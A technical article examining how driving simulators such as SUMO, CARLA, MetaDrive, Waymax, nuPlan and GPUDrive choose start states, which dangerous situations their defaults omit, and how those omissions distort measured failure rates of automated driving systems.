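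The tester can change most of this. CARLA accepts any position and direction for a new vehicle if the space is free, so a script can put one car just ahead of another. The script can also set each Traffic Manager vehicle's probability of ignoring red lights, or let the traffic drive for a while before the test begins, although the start states would then result from the Traffic Manager's cautious driving. The detailed driving settings are in CARLA's API reference rather than its tutorials. A tester should record the following distance and target speed, because they determine the gaps that develop during the warm-up.

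The *Traffic manager* tutorial also sets two random seeds to 0, one for the Traffic Manager and one for Python's random number generator, which picks the spawn points. This makes a run repeatable, but a tester who copies those lines and launches the script 1,000 times will get the same spawn points every time.

### MetaDrive repeats one scenario

MetaDrive is an open-source simulator for reinforcement learning. It can generate an unlimited number of road maps by joining blocks such as curves, ramps, intersections and roundabouts. However, MetaDrive's *Configuration* sets `num_scenarios` to 1 by default, so every reset produces the same map.

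In MetaDrive, the ego vehicle starts 5 m along its lane with no sideways offset. The setting for its starting speed, `spawn_velocity`, is empty, so the car should start at rest. The type of car is also fixed.

MetaDrive's default `traffic_density` is 0.1. MetaDrive's *Environments* reports an average of 8.0 other vehicles at that setting and 43.4 at 0.5 in a test on ten maps. PGDrive's *Environment Configuration*, which documents MetaDrive's predecessor, defines the density as vehicles per 10 m. If MetaDrive has kept that meaning, the default is one vehicle per 100 m of road.

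In MetaDrive's default traffic mode, `trigger`, these vehicles also stand still until the ego vehicle comes near. Cars inside a roundabout, for example, start moving only when the ego vehicle arrives. In `respawn` mode, vehicles start moving immediately, and MetaDrive puts them back at a spawn point after they reach their destinations.

Two other settings determine whether the default has any variety at all. One, `random_spawn_lane_index`, concerns the ego vehicle's lane. An example in the documentation switches it off, which suggests that it is normally on. The other, `random_traffic`, appears in PGDrive's documentation and separates the traffic from the map's random seed. With it off, each map always has the same traffic. If MetaDrive works the same way, a default three-lane road has at most three start states, one for each lane. A tester can count them:

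```python
from metadrive import MetaDriveEnv

env = MetaDriveEnv(dict(log_level=50))
starts = set()
for _ in range(100):
    env.reset()
    traffic = env.engine.traffic_manager.spawned_objects.values()
    starts.add(tuple(
        (round(float(c.position[0]), 1),
         round(float(c.position[1]), 1),
         round(float(c.speed), 1))
        for c in [env.agent, *traffic]))
print(len(starts))
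env.close()
```

A result of 1, 2 or 3 would mean that 10,000 episodes from this configuration test almost nothing beyond the first few starts.

MetaDrive's documentation recommends much more varied settings for experiments, with 1,000 scenarios for training, 200 different ones for testing, and random lane widths, lane counts and car models. In a sample of 50 of those training maps, the roads had two or three lanes and 50 different widths. These settings vary the surroundings, but the ego vehicle still starts 5 m along a lane with no assigned speed. To test a start at 25 m/s, the tester has to set `spawn_velocity`.

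A separate environment, SafeMetaDriveEnv, adds traffic cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a way to create near-accidents. On one map of five curves, raising the obstacle setting from 0.1 to 1 increased the number of objects from 12 to 27. Because the danger comes from obstacles in the road, the environment doesn't replace tests with short gaps between moving cars.

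### Log-based simulators copy recorded moments

A log-based simulator takes its start states from recordings of real traffic. The recordings contain moving vehicles, uneven gaps and combinations of speed and position that a programmer might not think to include. The tester doesn't have to invent a distribution of start states, but is limited to those in the recordings.

Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 100,000 recordings from dense city traffic, each 9 seconds long. The recordings give the position and speed of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that the recording car's sensors detected. Waymax uses the first second of a recording to set up the scene, then lets the driving software and the simulated traffic take over. That second also provides a short history for driving systems that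 keep a memory.

nuPlan uses 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe two ways to continue from a recorded start. The other road users can repeat their recorded movements exactly, or the vehicles can take their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula that highway-env also uses. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat the recording in both cases. MetaDrive can load recorded traffic as well and offers the same choice for vehicles.

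GPUDrive also uses Waymo's recordings but runs on graphics processors, at more than a million simulation steps per second. A driving policy can control many of the road users in a scene, so one recording can provide starts for several ego vehicles. Each ego vehicle's goal is its last recorded position.

In all of these simulators, randomness comes mainly from the choice of recording. If the tester picks the same recording twice, the positions and speeds at the start are identical. The possible starts therefore form a finite list, and a fast simulator can run all of them. Fu and colleagues report that one machine with eight graphics processors can run Waymax's full evaluation set of 44,000 scenarios in under two minutes. Further runs can vary the behaviour of the traffic but add no new starts.

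A list also leaves out some combinations of starting conditions. For example, it may not include an 8 m gap in a curve. The tester can find missing combinations with the paired plots described for highway-env.

### Why recorded traffic contains few near-crashes

Recordings of human driving rarely contain crashes. When Fu and colleagues replayed the human driving in Waymax, the simulator reported a collision in 0.61% of episodes, and they attribute even these to errors in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) also state in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that human drivers in the dataset rarely or never have collisions or leave the road.

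When Cornelisse and colleagues set goals in GPUDrive, they assume that a driving policy can reach each road user's last recorded position within 9 seconds, because the road user did. The task is fair because nearly every start has at least one safe continuation. But the dataset has almost no starts that led to a crash. Safety testers would most like to examine those starts, since a better driver might have avoided some of the crashes.

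Near-crashes are more common than crashes but still rare. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a search for difficult situations in 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving, in which the final filter kept 0.03% of the data. A random sample of 1,000 starts from similar driving would have about a one-in-four chance of including such a situation.

How companies collect recordings narrows them further. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues told their drivers to drive naturally and safely along known routes between fixed points, and left out night driving and heavy rain. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) points out that every scene in Waymo's data contains the Waymo vehicle that recorded it. If that vehicle is the ego vehicle, it starts with the gap to the car ahead that the Waymo car or its driver kept. A system that follows more closely would meet situations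 missing from the recordings.

Filtering for risk helps, but it doesn't produce an even mix of road users. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) selected risky encounters between pairs of road users. About 89% were between two cars, 6.4% between two pedestrians, and only 1.3% between a car and a bicycle. Even after filtering, a tester would have few starts for checking how a system handles cyclists.

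Benchmarks drawn from recordings can therefore be easy. The standard nuPlan test set, Val14, consists mostly of simple scenes with little interaction, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) found that a planner can score competitively on Val14 just by following its lane and checking for collisions. A later benchmark, interPlan, adds rare situations by editing nuPlan scenes by hand.

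Distelzweig and colleagues responded by ranking Waymo recordings instead of drawing them at random. A scene ranks higher if paths cross, many road users are nearby, the ego vehicle brakes or steers a lot, its time to collision falls below 3 seconds, or its route needs a turn or lane change. These features describe the whole 9 seconds, so a highly ranked scene can still begin calmly. A tester who wants dangerous start states would have to start the episode later in the recording.

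### What filters on "trivial" road users change

Many vehicles in the Waymo recordings hardly move. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports that in many scenes 25% to 75% of the road users start at or very close to their goals. These include parked cars, and a driving policy that controls a parked car has already succeeded when the episode begins.

GPUDrive's default mode, called "all nontrivial", gives the policy control only of road users that start more than 2 m from their goals. In a sample of 512 scenes, the policy controlled an average of about 11 road users per scene. Parked cars stay in the scene as obstacles, and in Cornelisse and colleagues' version the policy can't distinguish them from cars that have only stopped temporarily.

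This filter changes the measured failure rate. Suppose a scene has 20 vehicles, 10 of them parked, and one of the moving vehicles runs off the road. The failure rate is 5% if the tester counts every vehicle and 10% if the tester counts only those that had to drive. The second figure is more informative, but the driving is the same in both cases, so failure rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same filter.

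The reported rates also depend on how the tester averages the results. Cornelisse and colleagues calculate one set of rates by averaging across scenes, so a failure in a scene with two controlled vehicles counts five times as much as one in a scene with ten. They also report rates over all vehicles together.

The filter classifies cars by their distance to the goal, regardless of danger. A car that waits at a red light for the whole 9 seconds is therefore trivial, even if another car is approaching quickly from behind. So is a car that creeps forward 1 m in a queue. The policy never controls either car, so a test in this mode provides no evidence about whether the policy would keep a car stopped when it should.

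A second filter applies to vehicles that can't reach their goals. About 2% of goals are unreachable because the dataset mislabels part of the road. Kazemkhani and colleagues give the example of a car park exit marked as a solid road edge. GPUDrive makes the affected vehicles repeat their recorded paths and doesn't count them as controlled. This prevents false failures, but if many of the errors are at car park exits, the test will include too few controlled cars pulling out of car parks.

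### Why developers choose these defaults

SUMO's defaults suit the study of traffic flow. In July 2025 a user asked on SUMO's mailing list whether vehicles should enter in the best available lane by default, because entering in the rightmost one limits the flow onto a road to what a single lane can carry. Jakob, a SUMO developer, agreed in his reply, *Default of departLane*, that the "best" setting works better on roads with several lanes, but defended the existing default because it suits vehicles that start from a home address. A car leaving a driveway also plausibly starts at rest and waits for a safe gap. With the same defaults, cars in a motorway test start this way too.

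When one vehicle cannot enter a road, SUMO stops trying to insert others on that road until the next simulation step. This has been the default since version 0.18.0 because it is much faster in congested networks.

CARLA's evenly spread spawn points save users the long work of choosing positions by hand for a whole city of traffic. CARLA also sensibly refuses to create a car on top of another one, since two real cars can't occupy the same space and a collision at the first step wouldn't test the driving system. SUMO's safe-distance checks go much further, and also remove starts that are physically possible and that a good driver could survive.

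MetaDrive's developers wanted to maximise the interaction between the ego vehicle and other traffic. If cars inside an intersection started moving at the reset, they might leave before the ego vehicle arrived, so `trigger` mode makes them wait. The documentation gives no comparable reason for the default of one scenario. A single scenario makes a first run quick and repeatable, and it is easier to learn. But Li and colleagues warn against training on one map, because the resulting policies did much worse on maps not used in training.

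Faster learning is another reason for GPUDrive's filter, since controlling parked cars would teach a policy very little. At its peak, the simulator processes about 2.3 million road-user steps per second, but only about 200,000 of those belong to road users that have to drive somewhere.

Fu and colleagues started episodes in their log-based simulator from recorded driving to reduce the difference between simulated and real performance. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded human drivers so that software trained on the data would not copy the faults of an automated system. They excluded night and heavy rain because those conditions would have made the automatic labels for other road users less accurate. These choices improve the data for training and for comparing planners in ordinary traffic, but they also remove some conditions in which a safety tester would expect failures.

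### The defaults side by side

The CARLA row describes the tutorial recipe, since CARLA itself does not place any traffic until a script asks for it.

| Simulator | Ego position | Ego speed | Other road users at the start | Excluded by default | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Rightmost usable lane, centred, rear at the beginning of the road | 0 | Enter at their own departure times, with the same defaults | Overlaps, unsafe gaps ahead or behind, too little room to brake for a junction or stop | Undated online documentation; lane default discussed in July 2025 |
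| CARLA | Random predefined spawn point | 0 | Up to 50 stationary vehicles at random spawn points | Spawns at or close to another vehicle, or inside an object | 0.9.14 and 0.9.15 |
| MetaDrive | 5 m along a lane, centred | None assigned | About 8 vehicles on average, stationary until the ego vehicle is near | Every generated map except one | 0.4.1.2 |
| Waymax | From the recording | From the recording | From the recording | Anything not recorded | October 2023 |
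| nuPlan | From the recording | From the recording | From the recording | Anything not recorded, including night and heavy rain | March 2024 |
| GPUDrive | From the recording | From the recording | From the recording | Anything not recorded; control of road users within 2 m of their goals | August 2024 |

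## Finding the dangerous situations that the default starts leave out

A tester can audit a simulator to find the range of starts it can produce, but also needs a list of dangerous situations from outside the simulator to see what that range leaves out. Crash records are a good source because every entry describes something that went wrong on a real road.

### Crash types as a checklist

A pre-crash typology sorts crashes by how the vehicles were moving and by the event that made the crash imminent. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has published several. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorted 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 types. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) revised the list to 36 types and arranged most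 of them in nine groups, which account for 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes.

The yearly averages below come from *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Salaani and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same five years of data on cars, vans and light trucks. The last column compares each group with the starting conditions in highway-v0.

| Crash group | Crashes a year | Fatal crashes a year | Present in highway-v0's starts? |
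|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,756,000 | 1,623 | Only with the ego vehicle behind a car at 21 to 24 m/s |
| Crossing paths | 1,152,000 | 4,086 | No junctions |
| Lane change | 698,000 | 875 | Cars in other lanes, but none partway across a line |
| Road departure | 563,000 | 6,536 | Ego vehicle always centred and straight |
| Control loss | 473,000 | 4,529 | Same |
| Animal | 298,000 | 103 | No animals |
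| Opposite direction | 101,000 | 3,288 | No oncoming traffic |
| Pedestrian | 71,000 | 3,732 | No pedestrians |
| Cyclist | 48,000 | 518 | No cyclists |

The order of priority depends on whether the tester counts all crashes or only fatal ones. Rear-end crashes make up 34% of the crashes in the table but 6% of the fatal ones. About one in 19 pedestrian crashes is fatal, compared with one in 1,100 rear-end crashes, so pedestrian crashes rank eighth in total number but fourth in number of fatal crashes.

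Some groups fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. A motorway system doesn't need tests at crossroads. The national counts are also less relevant to such a system, because the count of rear-end crashes, for example, includes those on other roads. Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau deal with this in *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*. They match each automated function to crash location, pre-crash scenario, driving conditions, travel speed and driver condition, then search the national databases for crashes that fit. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an operational design domain completely, so a tester should keep the borderline groups.

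These counts describe human drivers, and automated vehicles crash differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in reports that US operators of automated vehicles must file with the mix in police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. These ratios don't show how often either kind of vehicle crashes, but they agree with a Waymo study that Jang cites. Among eleven groups of crashes over 56.7 million miles, that study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

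Testers should still include junctions when testing another system, since the low share of junction crashes in these fleets may result from years of work on junctions. The list of human crash types may also lack types specific to automated driving, so testers should add cases from automated-vehicle crash reports.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025) surveys classification systems from various countries and research projects, which may better suit tests outside the United States. It doesn't cover test scenarios for automated driving, so the tester still has to translate crash types into start states.

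### Turning a crash type into start variables

The comparison has five steps:

1. Remove the crash types that cannot happen in the operational design domain.
2. Write each remaining type as positions, speeds, headings and surroundings, with a range for each.
3. Compare those ranges with the simulator's starting distribution, and mark each type as present, partly present or absent.
4. For the types that are partly present or absent, run full episodes and measure whether traffic reaches the situation after the start.
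5. Rank the remaining gaps by how often such crashes happen and how often they kill.

Step 2 takes the most work because crash types contain few numbers. "Lead vehicle stopped" means that a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane has a speed of 0, but it doesn't specify the gap or the ego vehicle's speed. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), the first part of the NHTSA project, suggests ranges to start from. For rear-end scenarios, the other vehicle travels at 0 to 129 km/h, brakes at up to 1.5 g, and starts braking when the ego vehicle is 1 to 100 m away. The road's friction coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 1.

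Driving data can show which values in such ranges are common. Police reports describe manoeuvres, light and weather but don't record speed continuously. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines ten years of US crash records with a study that recorded about 34 million miles of everyday driving. Its example is turning at intersections, which accounted for 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal crashes and 13.3% of those in fatal ones. The crash records supply the road layout and the types of road user, and more than 2 million recorded turns supply speeds and sideways accelerations.

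Nearly all of those turns were uneventful, so their speeds may be lower than those before crashes. The driving study also has continuous speed records for about 7,000 near-crashes, 12.7% of which match the turning scenario. These near-crashes are a smaller but probably better source of dangerous starts.

Step 4 is necessary because a scenario can run without producing the intended situation. In an example from the 2021 report by Rao and colleagues, the car ahead is supposed to brake once the ego vehicle comes within 20 m. A system that keeps a longer gap never triggers the braking, and the test records a pass.

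### Traffic behind, beside and ahead

The default starts leave out the situation where a faster vehicle is a short distance behind the ego vehicle in the same lane. Highway-v0 excludes it because every other car starts ahead of the ego vehicle. SUMO delays a vehicle's entry until traffic behind is at a safe distance, and in CARLA's tutorial setup all closing speeds are 0 at the start.

In highway-v0, the ego vehicle's driving can produce only a mild version of a faster car approaching from behind. The ego vehicle can overtake a car and then slow to its lowest target speed of 20 m/s, but no other car has a target speed above 24 m/s, so the closing speed is at most about 4 m/s. In a log-based simulator that replays recorded movements exactly, a following car doesn't react if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. It may then hit the ego vehicle, even though a real driver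 would have braked.

In real traffic, automated vehicles in rear-end crashes are usually the ones struck. Among the more serious of these crashes, Jang found that automated vehicles were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle, while human drivers were struck about as often as they struck others. Abrupt braking by automated vehicles could contribute to this difference. Jang sees no sign of it, because automated vehicles were not stationary more often than human-driven cars in these crashes, but that evidence is indirect. A simulator with no traffic behind the ego vehicle cannot show whether a new system's braking would cause rear-end crashes, so software that brakes hard for no reason could pass every episode.

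To measure this gap, the tester can calculate the time to collision between the ego vehicle and the car behind it, and record the minimum for each episode along with how hard the ego vehicle was braking at that moment.

A cut-in at a short gap begins with a car in the next lane, slightly ahead and already moving sideways. The variables that define this start are the gap, the speed difference, the sideways position and the heading. Highway-v0 excludes it because every car starts in the centre of its lane, pointing straight along it, and the nearest car ahead is at least 13 m away. SUMO also centres its vehicles by default, and CARLA's tutorial starts them at rest.

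*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which includes 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, reports only one collision in which the Waymo vehicle ran into the rear of another vehicle, and that collision was simulated. The other vehicle had cut in and braked immediately. Because the braking happens after the simulation starts, a tester who wants to recreate this case has to script the braking as well as set the other vehicle's starting position.

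Cars in highway-v0 change lanes, so they can cut in front of the ego vehicle during a run. To measure how close these cut-ins are, the tester can flag each moment when a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane and becomes the nearest car ahead, then record the gap and closing speed. The check should exclude lane changes by the ego vehicle, since those also change which car is nearest.

"Lead vehicle stopped" was the most common crash type in Najm and colleagues' 2004 data, with 975,000 crashes, or 16% of the total. In about half of the two-vehicle cases, the vehicle ahead had just braked to a stop, so an episode that starts with moving traffic could reach the same situation.

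In highway-v0, SUMO and CARLA's tutorial, no episode begins with the ego vehicle approaching a stopped car at speed. Every car in highway-v0 starts at 21 m/s or faster, and in the other two every car starts at rest, including the ego vehicle. Runs with traffic lights will often reach this situation later, but usually with plenty of warning. MetaDrive's traffic waits for the ego vehicle and then starts to move, so testing with a car that stays stopped requires MetaDrive's separate obstacle environment or a change to the script.

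A stopped-vehicle scenario with little warning is harder to find. The 2023 report by Rao and colleagues adds one to NHTSA's scenarios, called a "suddenly revealed stopped vehicle". The car ahead changes lane and exposes a stationary one. The report also reviews a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, in which a car using driver assistance ran into a stationary fire truck.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 m behind a 5 m long car, both travelling at 25 m/s. The car leaves the lane 37.5 m before a stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle is then 30 + 5 + 37.5 = 72.5 m from the stationary vehicle and would reach it in 2.9 seconds at its current speed. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 m, which leaves 10 m, or 0.4 seconds, to react.

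Before the lane change, the time to collision with the nearest car is infinite, so an audit limited to that car would classify this start as harmless. The tester should calculate the time to collision for every vehicle ahead in the lane and record when each one first becomes visible to the ego vehicle.

The ego vehicle in highway-v0 has a minimum target speed of 20 m/s, so if a tester adds a stopped car, the ego vehicle can only steer around it. If traffic blocks the other lanes, a crash may be unavoidable under any driving policy.

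### Junctions and hidden pedestrians

One dangerous situation is two vehicles due at a junction at the same moment. The difference in their arrival times depends on each vehicle's starting speed and its starting distance from the point where their paths cross. A simulator can vary all four of these values and still rarely produce a difference near zero.

Highway-v0 and the merge task have no crossroads. The intersection task in highway-env creates a conflict, but with a narrow range of timings. If both vehicles hold their starting speeds, the ego vehicle reaches the end of its approach road about 0.9 seconds before the challenger on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. It gets there first in about 96% of the starts that include a challenger from another road. The challenger is already entering the intersection when the ego vehicle arrives in only about 4% of these starts.

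SUMO's insertion checks keep out vehicles that could not brake in time to give way at a junction. Vehicles that enter farther back can still reach the junction at the same time, but one of them normally yields. Recorded traffic contains many cases where vehicles arrived at nearly the same time and the drivers avoided a crash.

A tester should measure the difference between the two vehicles' expected arrival times at the shared area, once at the start of the run and again when the ego vehicle reaches the last point where it could stop. After the run, the time between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it shows how close they came to colliding. If the expected arrival times match at the start but this gap is always several seconds, the background drivers are resolving the conflict before the ego vehicle has to.

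When a parked van or other obstacle hides a pedestrian until late, the start variables are the positions of the pedestrian, the obstacle and the ego vehicle, and the speeds of the pedestrian and the ego vehicle. Together they determine how far away the ego vehicle is when the pedestrian first becomes visible.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car covers 20 m in 1.4 seconds. To stop within that distance it must brake at 4.8 m/s² if it reacts instantly, or at 7.4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The test is much easier if the same pedestrian is visible from 60 m away at the start.

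The highway-env tasks and CARLA's tutorial traffic contain no pedestrians, so no run, however long, can include one stepping out from behind a van. Log-based simulators include only the pedestrians that the recording car's sensors detected. Someone completely hidden behind a van may be missing from the first time step and appear in the data only when they step out.

Some simulators also exclude hidden pedestrians in a less obvious way, by giving the driving policy the exact position of every road user. The policy then receives the position of a person behind a van from the start, as if the van weren't there. The tester should check what the system under test receives, then draw a line from the ego vehicle's sensors to the pedestrian at each step and record the distance at which the line is first clear.

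Crash records are a weak guide to how common obscured views are. Najm and colleagues report that 3% of drivers in light-vehicle crashes had an obscured view, but for another 26% this was unknown.

### The ego vehicle's own state and the road surface

Road departure and control loss account for 20% of the crashes in the nine groups and 44% of the fatal ones, but default starts rarely place the ego vehicle off-centre, badly angled or too fast, as it might be before such a crash. Highway-v0, SUMO and MetaDrive all centre it in its lane, and highway-v0 also starts it straight and below the speed limit.

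A small angle is enough to make a start difficult. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of space on either side. At 25 m/s, if it points 3 degrees away from the lane direction, it drifts sideways at 1.3 m/s and touches the line after 0.7 seconds. If it also starts 0.5 m closer to that line, it touches it after 0.3 seconds.

In their 2021 report, Rao and colleagues left out control loss and road departure as separate scenarios. They reasoned that a test would have to command the system to steer off the road, which would measure whether it follows commands instead of how it drives. Changing the start state avoids this problem because the simulator places the car at an angle and the system has full control from the first step.

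An evasive manoeuvre might leave the car off-centre or at an angle to its lane, but this will rarely happen with a system that normally keeps to its lane. The tester can record the largest sideways offset, heading error and excess speed in each episode. Najm and colleagues list speeding for 12% of drivers in light-vehicle crashes. A system that always obeys the limit may never start a real drive too fast, but it can still find itself going too fast when the limit drops suddenly or a curve is sharper than its map shows.

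Roads were wet or slippery in 24% of the 2004 crashes. Highway-v0 has no friction setting, and nuPlan's recordings leave out heavy rain. Traffic cannot make a dry road slippery during an episode, so if the simulator sets grip at the reset and then holds it constant, a run that starts on a dry road will never test low grip.

Rain in the simulator's images is not evidence of low grip, because the weather setting may change only what the cameras see. The tester can check with one braking test. On a level road, the shortest stopping distance is

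$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 25 m/s, a car needs about 40 m at a coefficient of 0.8 and 106 m at 0.3. If full braking takes the same distance in the "dry" and "rain" settings, the simulator has tested only the effect of rain on perception.

### Combinations and situation coverage

NHTSA's typology assigns each crash to one type, so it has no separate entry for a stopped car on a wet curve. A tester can cover every type on the list and still miss situations that combine several difficulties.

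Situation coverage measures the share of these combinations that a test has tried. Alexander and colleagues introduced the idea for autonomous systems in general. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) repeats an example with 15 junction shapes and four kinds of road user (cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians). If the ego vehicle has to meet each kind at each junction shape, the test needs 15 × 4 = 60 cases.

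A smaller grid shows how a test can vary every feature and still miss most of their combinations. Suppose a tester builds four scenarios, each on its own map:

| | Straight road | Curve | Hill crest | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing car | Tested | – | – | – |
| Cut-in | – | Tested | – | – |
| Car closing from behind | – | – | Tested | – |
| Pedestrian steps out | – | – | – | Tested |

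The test covers only 4 of the 16 combinations of road feature and traffic situation. Plotting features and situations separately would not reveal this gap, because the test includes every one of them. It never places a stopped car just beyond a hill crest, for example, where the system would see it late. Running each scenario 10,000 times with different speeds would still leave the same 12 combinations untested.

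Filling all 16 cells can still miss combinations once there is a third feature, such as whether the road is wet. Suppose the tester runs one case per cell, alternating dry and wet roads like the squares of a chessboard. Every road feature and every traffic situation then appears in both dry and wet conditions, but the test covers only 16 of the 32 three-way combinations. For example, it might include a standing car in a curve only when the road is dry.

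The tester can fill such a grid from the records of resets and complete episodes, counting situations present at the start separately from those that arise later. Some empty cells will be impossible or outside the operational design domain. Cells can also be too broad, since a standing car on a straight road falls in the same cell whether the ego vehicle is 200 m away or 30 m. Gaps and speeds therefore need their own divisions, which make the grid grow quickly. With three ranges for each, the 60 junction cases become 540.

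Situation coverage helps testers find situations they have left out, but it has not proved better than random selection at finding failures. Proma and Alexander tested a car at a T-junction in CARLA after adding three faults to its detection and emergency braking. One fault raised the confidence threshold for detecting a car from 0.70 to 0.80. Random selection exposed the faults more often than a generator guided by situation coverage, contrary to what they expected. Earlier experiments they cite also found that the guided method had no significant advantage in detecting faults, although it covered more of the possible situations in the same computing time.

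Both methods in the experiment chose from a space that the researchers had already widened, so the experiment doesn't show that default starts would have done as well. The guided generator also counted how often it had used each value, such as a level of rain or a kind of junction encounter, and favoured the less-used ones. This evens out how often each value appears but doesn't directly seek untried combinations, and the four-scenario grid has the same weakness.

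## How much test results change when the starts change

A hypothetical driving system meets a dangerous start in one of every 10,000 real episodes. It fails in 20% of the episodes with dangerous starts and in one in a million of the others. In 10 million real episodes, it would meet 1,000 dangerous starts and fail in 200 of them, and the remaining episodes would add about 10 failures. Its true failure rate is therefore 210 in 10 million, or 2.1 in 100,000.

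A simulator that never produces the dangerous starts would record only the 10 other failures, as long as traffic doesn't create the same situations later in a run. The measured failure rate would be about one in a million, or 1/21 of the true rate.

Such a test can also rank two systems wrongly. Suppose a second hypothetical system fails in 5% of the dangerous starts and in two in a million other starts. In 10 million real episodes, it would fail 50 + 20 = 70 times, a third as often as the first system. In the simulator, it would fail 20 times and the first system 10 times, so the second system would look twice as bad.

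The size of the error depends on how often a system fails from ordinary starts. If the first system failed in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, its true failure rate would be 1.2 in 10,000, only slightly above the 1 in 10,000 measured in the simulator. Missing starts therefore distort results most for systems that almost never fail in ordinary traffic, which are the systems developers are most likely to put on the road.

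Real experiments show effects of very different sizes, partly because many of them change the traffic or the sensor noise along with the starts.

### Changing only the starting distribution

The clearest evidence comes from calculation. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, worked out failure probabilities for two vehicles that steer with the help of a neural network. One is a simulated model racing car with lidar, and the other is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway with a camera. The method has four steps:

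1. Divide the vehicle's possible positions and headings into a finite list of states.
2. Give the network many sensor readings from each state, and count how often it estimates the state correctly and how often it makes each kind of mistake.
3. Combine those counts with the steering rule and the vehicle's motion, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step.
4. Repeat that step for the length of the run, which gives the probability $b(s)$ that a run from start $s$ ends in an error.

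The error probability for a whole test is the average of $b(s)$ over the starting distribution. It can be calculated for a different starting distribution without changing the network, the steering rule or the length of the run.

Watson and colleagues set conditions on the starting distribution and found the worst distribution that meets each one. Under the strict condition, at least 90% of runs start exactly in the centre and pointing straight ahead. Under the lax condition, at least 90% start near the centre, and under the off-centre condition, at least 90% start on the right-hand side. An error means straying too far from the centre line for the aircraft, and hitting the edge of the track or taking too long over a section of it for the car.

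| Task | Strict | Lax | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, four left turns | 33.8% | 58.6% | 80.4% |
| Car, four right turns | 6.9% | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| Car, four straights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car, right turn, two straights, left turn | 51.4% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Aircraft, bright light | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Aircraft, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |

For the aircraft in bright light, off-centre starts make an error seven times as likely. On four straights, the car handles every start the conditions allow. On the track that ends in a left turn, the error probability is high but hardly depends on the start. Most of the errors probably happen in that last turn, after the car has driven three other sections and its starting position no longer matters much. The start matters most when the difficult part of the run comes soon after it.

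Lighting is also part of the start state, and it matters more than position here. The network estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues pooled the two sets of images and found an error probability of 30.7% under the strict condition, which isn't accurate for either bright or dark taxiways.

These figures are worst cases computed from coarse models, so they don't predict how often a real vehicle would fail. The model also treats perception mistakes at each step as independent, whereas a real camera that makes a mistake may repeat it a moment later. Comparing the columns still gives sound evidence that changing only the starting conditions can multiply the failure rate for some tasks and leave it unchanged for others.

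### The road the other car arrives on

The largest set of simulated runs comes from highway-env's intersection, in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Its researchers replaced the simulator's default starts with ranges of their own. If the lanes are 4 m wide, the ego vehicle started 35 to 65 m from the intersection and one other car started 25 to 45 m from it. The ego vehicle always came from the south. The researchers ran the test separately for each road that the other car could arrive on:

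| Other car arrives from | Runs | Collisions | Collisions per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, on the ego vehicle's own road | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| North, from the opposite side | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 |

The rate for the north is about 520 times the rate for the south. All four tests used the same driving software, noise level and run length. The arrival road also determines which paths can cross later, so the differences in the table reflect the whole encounter, not just the starting positions.

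The overall failure rate depends almost entirely on how often the tester has the other car come from each of the four roads. Dividing all 5,020 collisions by all 770.7 million runs gives 6.5 per million, because more than nine runs out of ten used the safest road. If the other car were equally likely to come from each road, the rate would be 218 per million. Leaving out the north road and using the other three equally would give about 39 per million, less than a fifth of the rate with all four.

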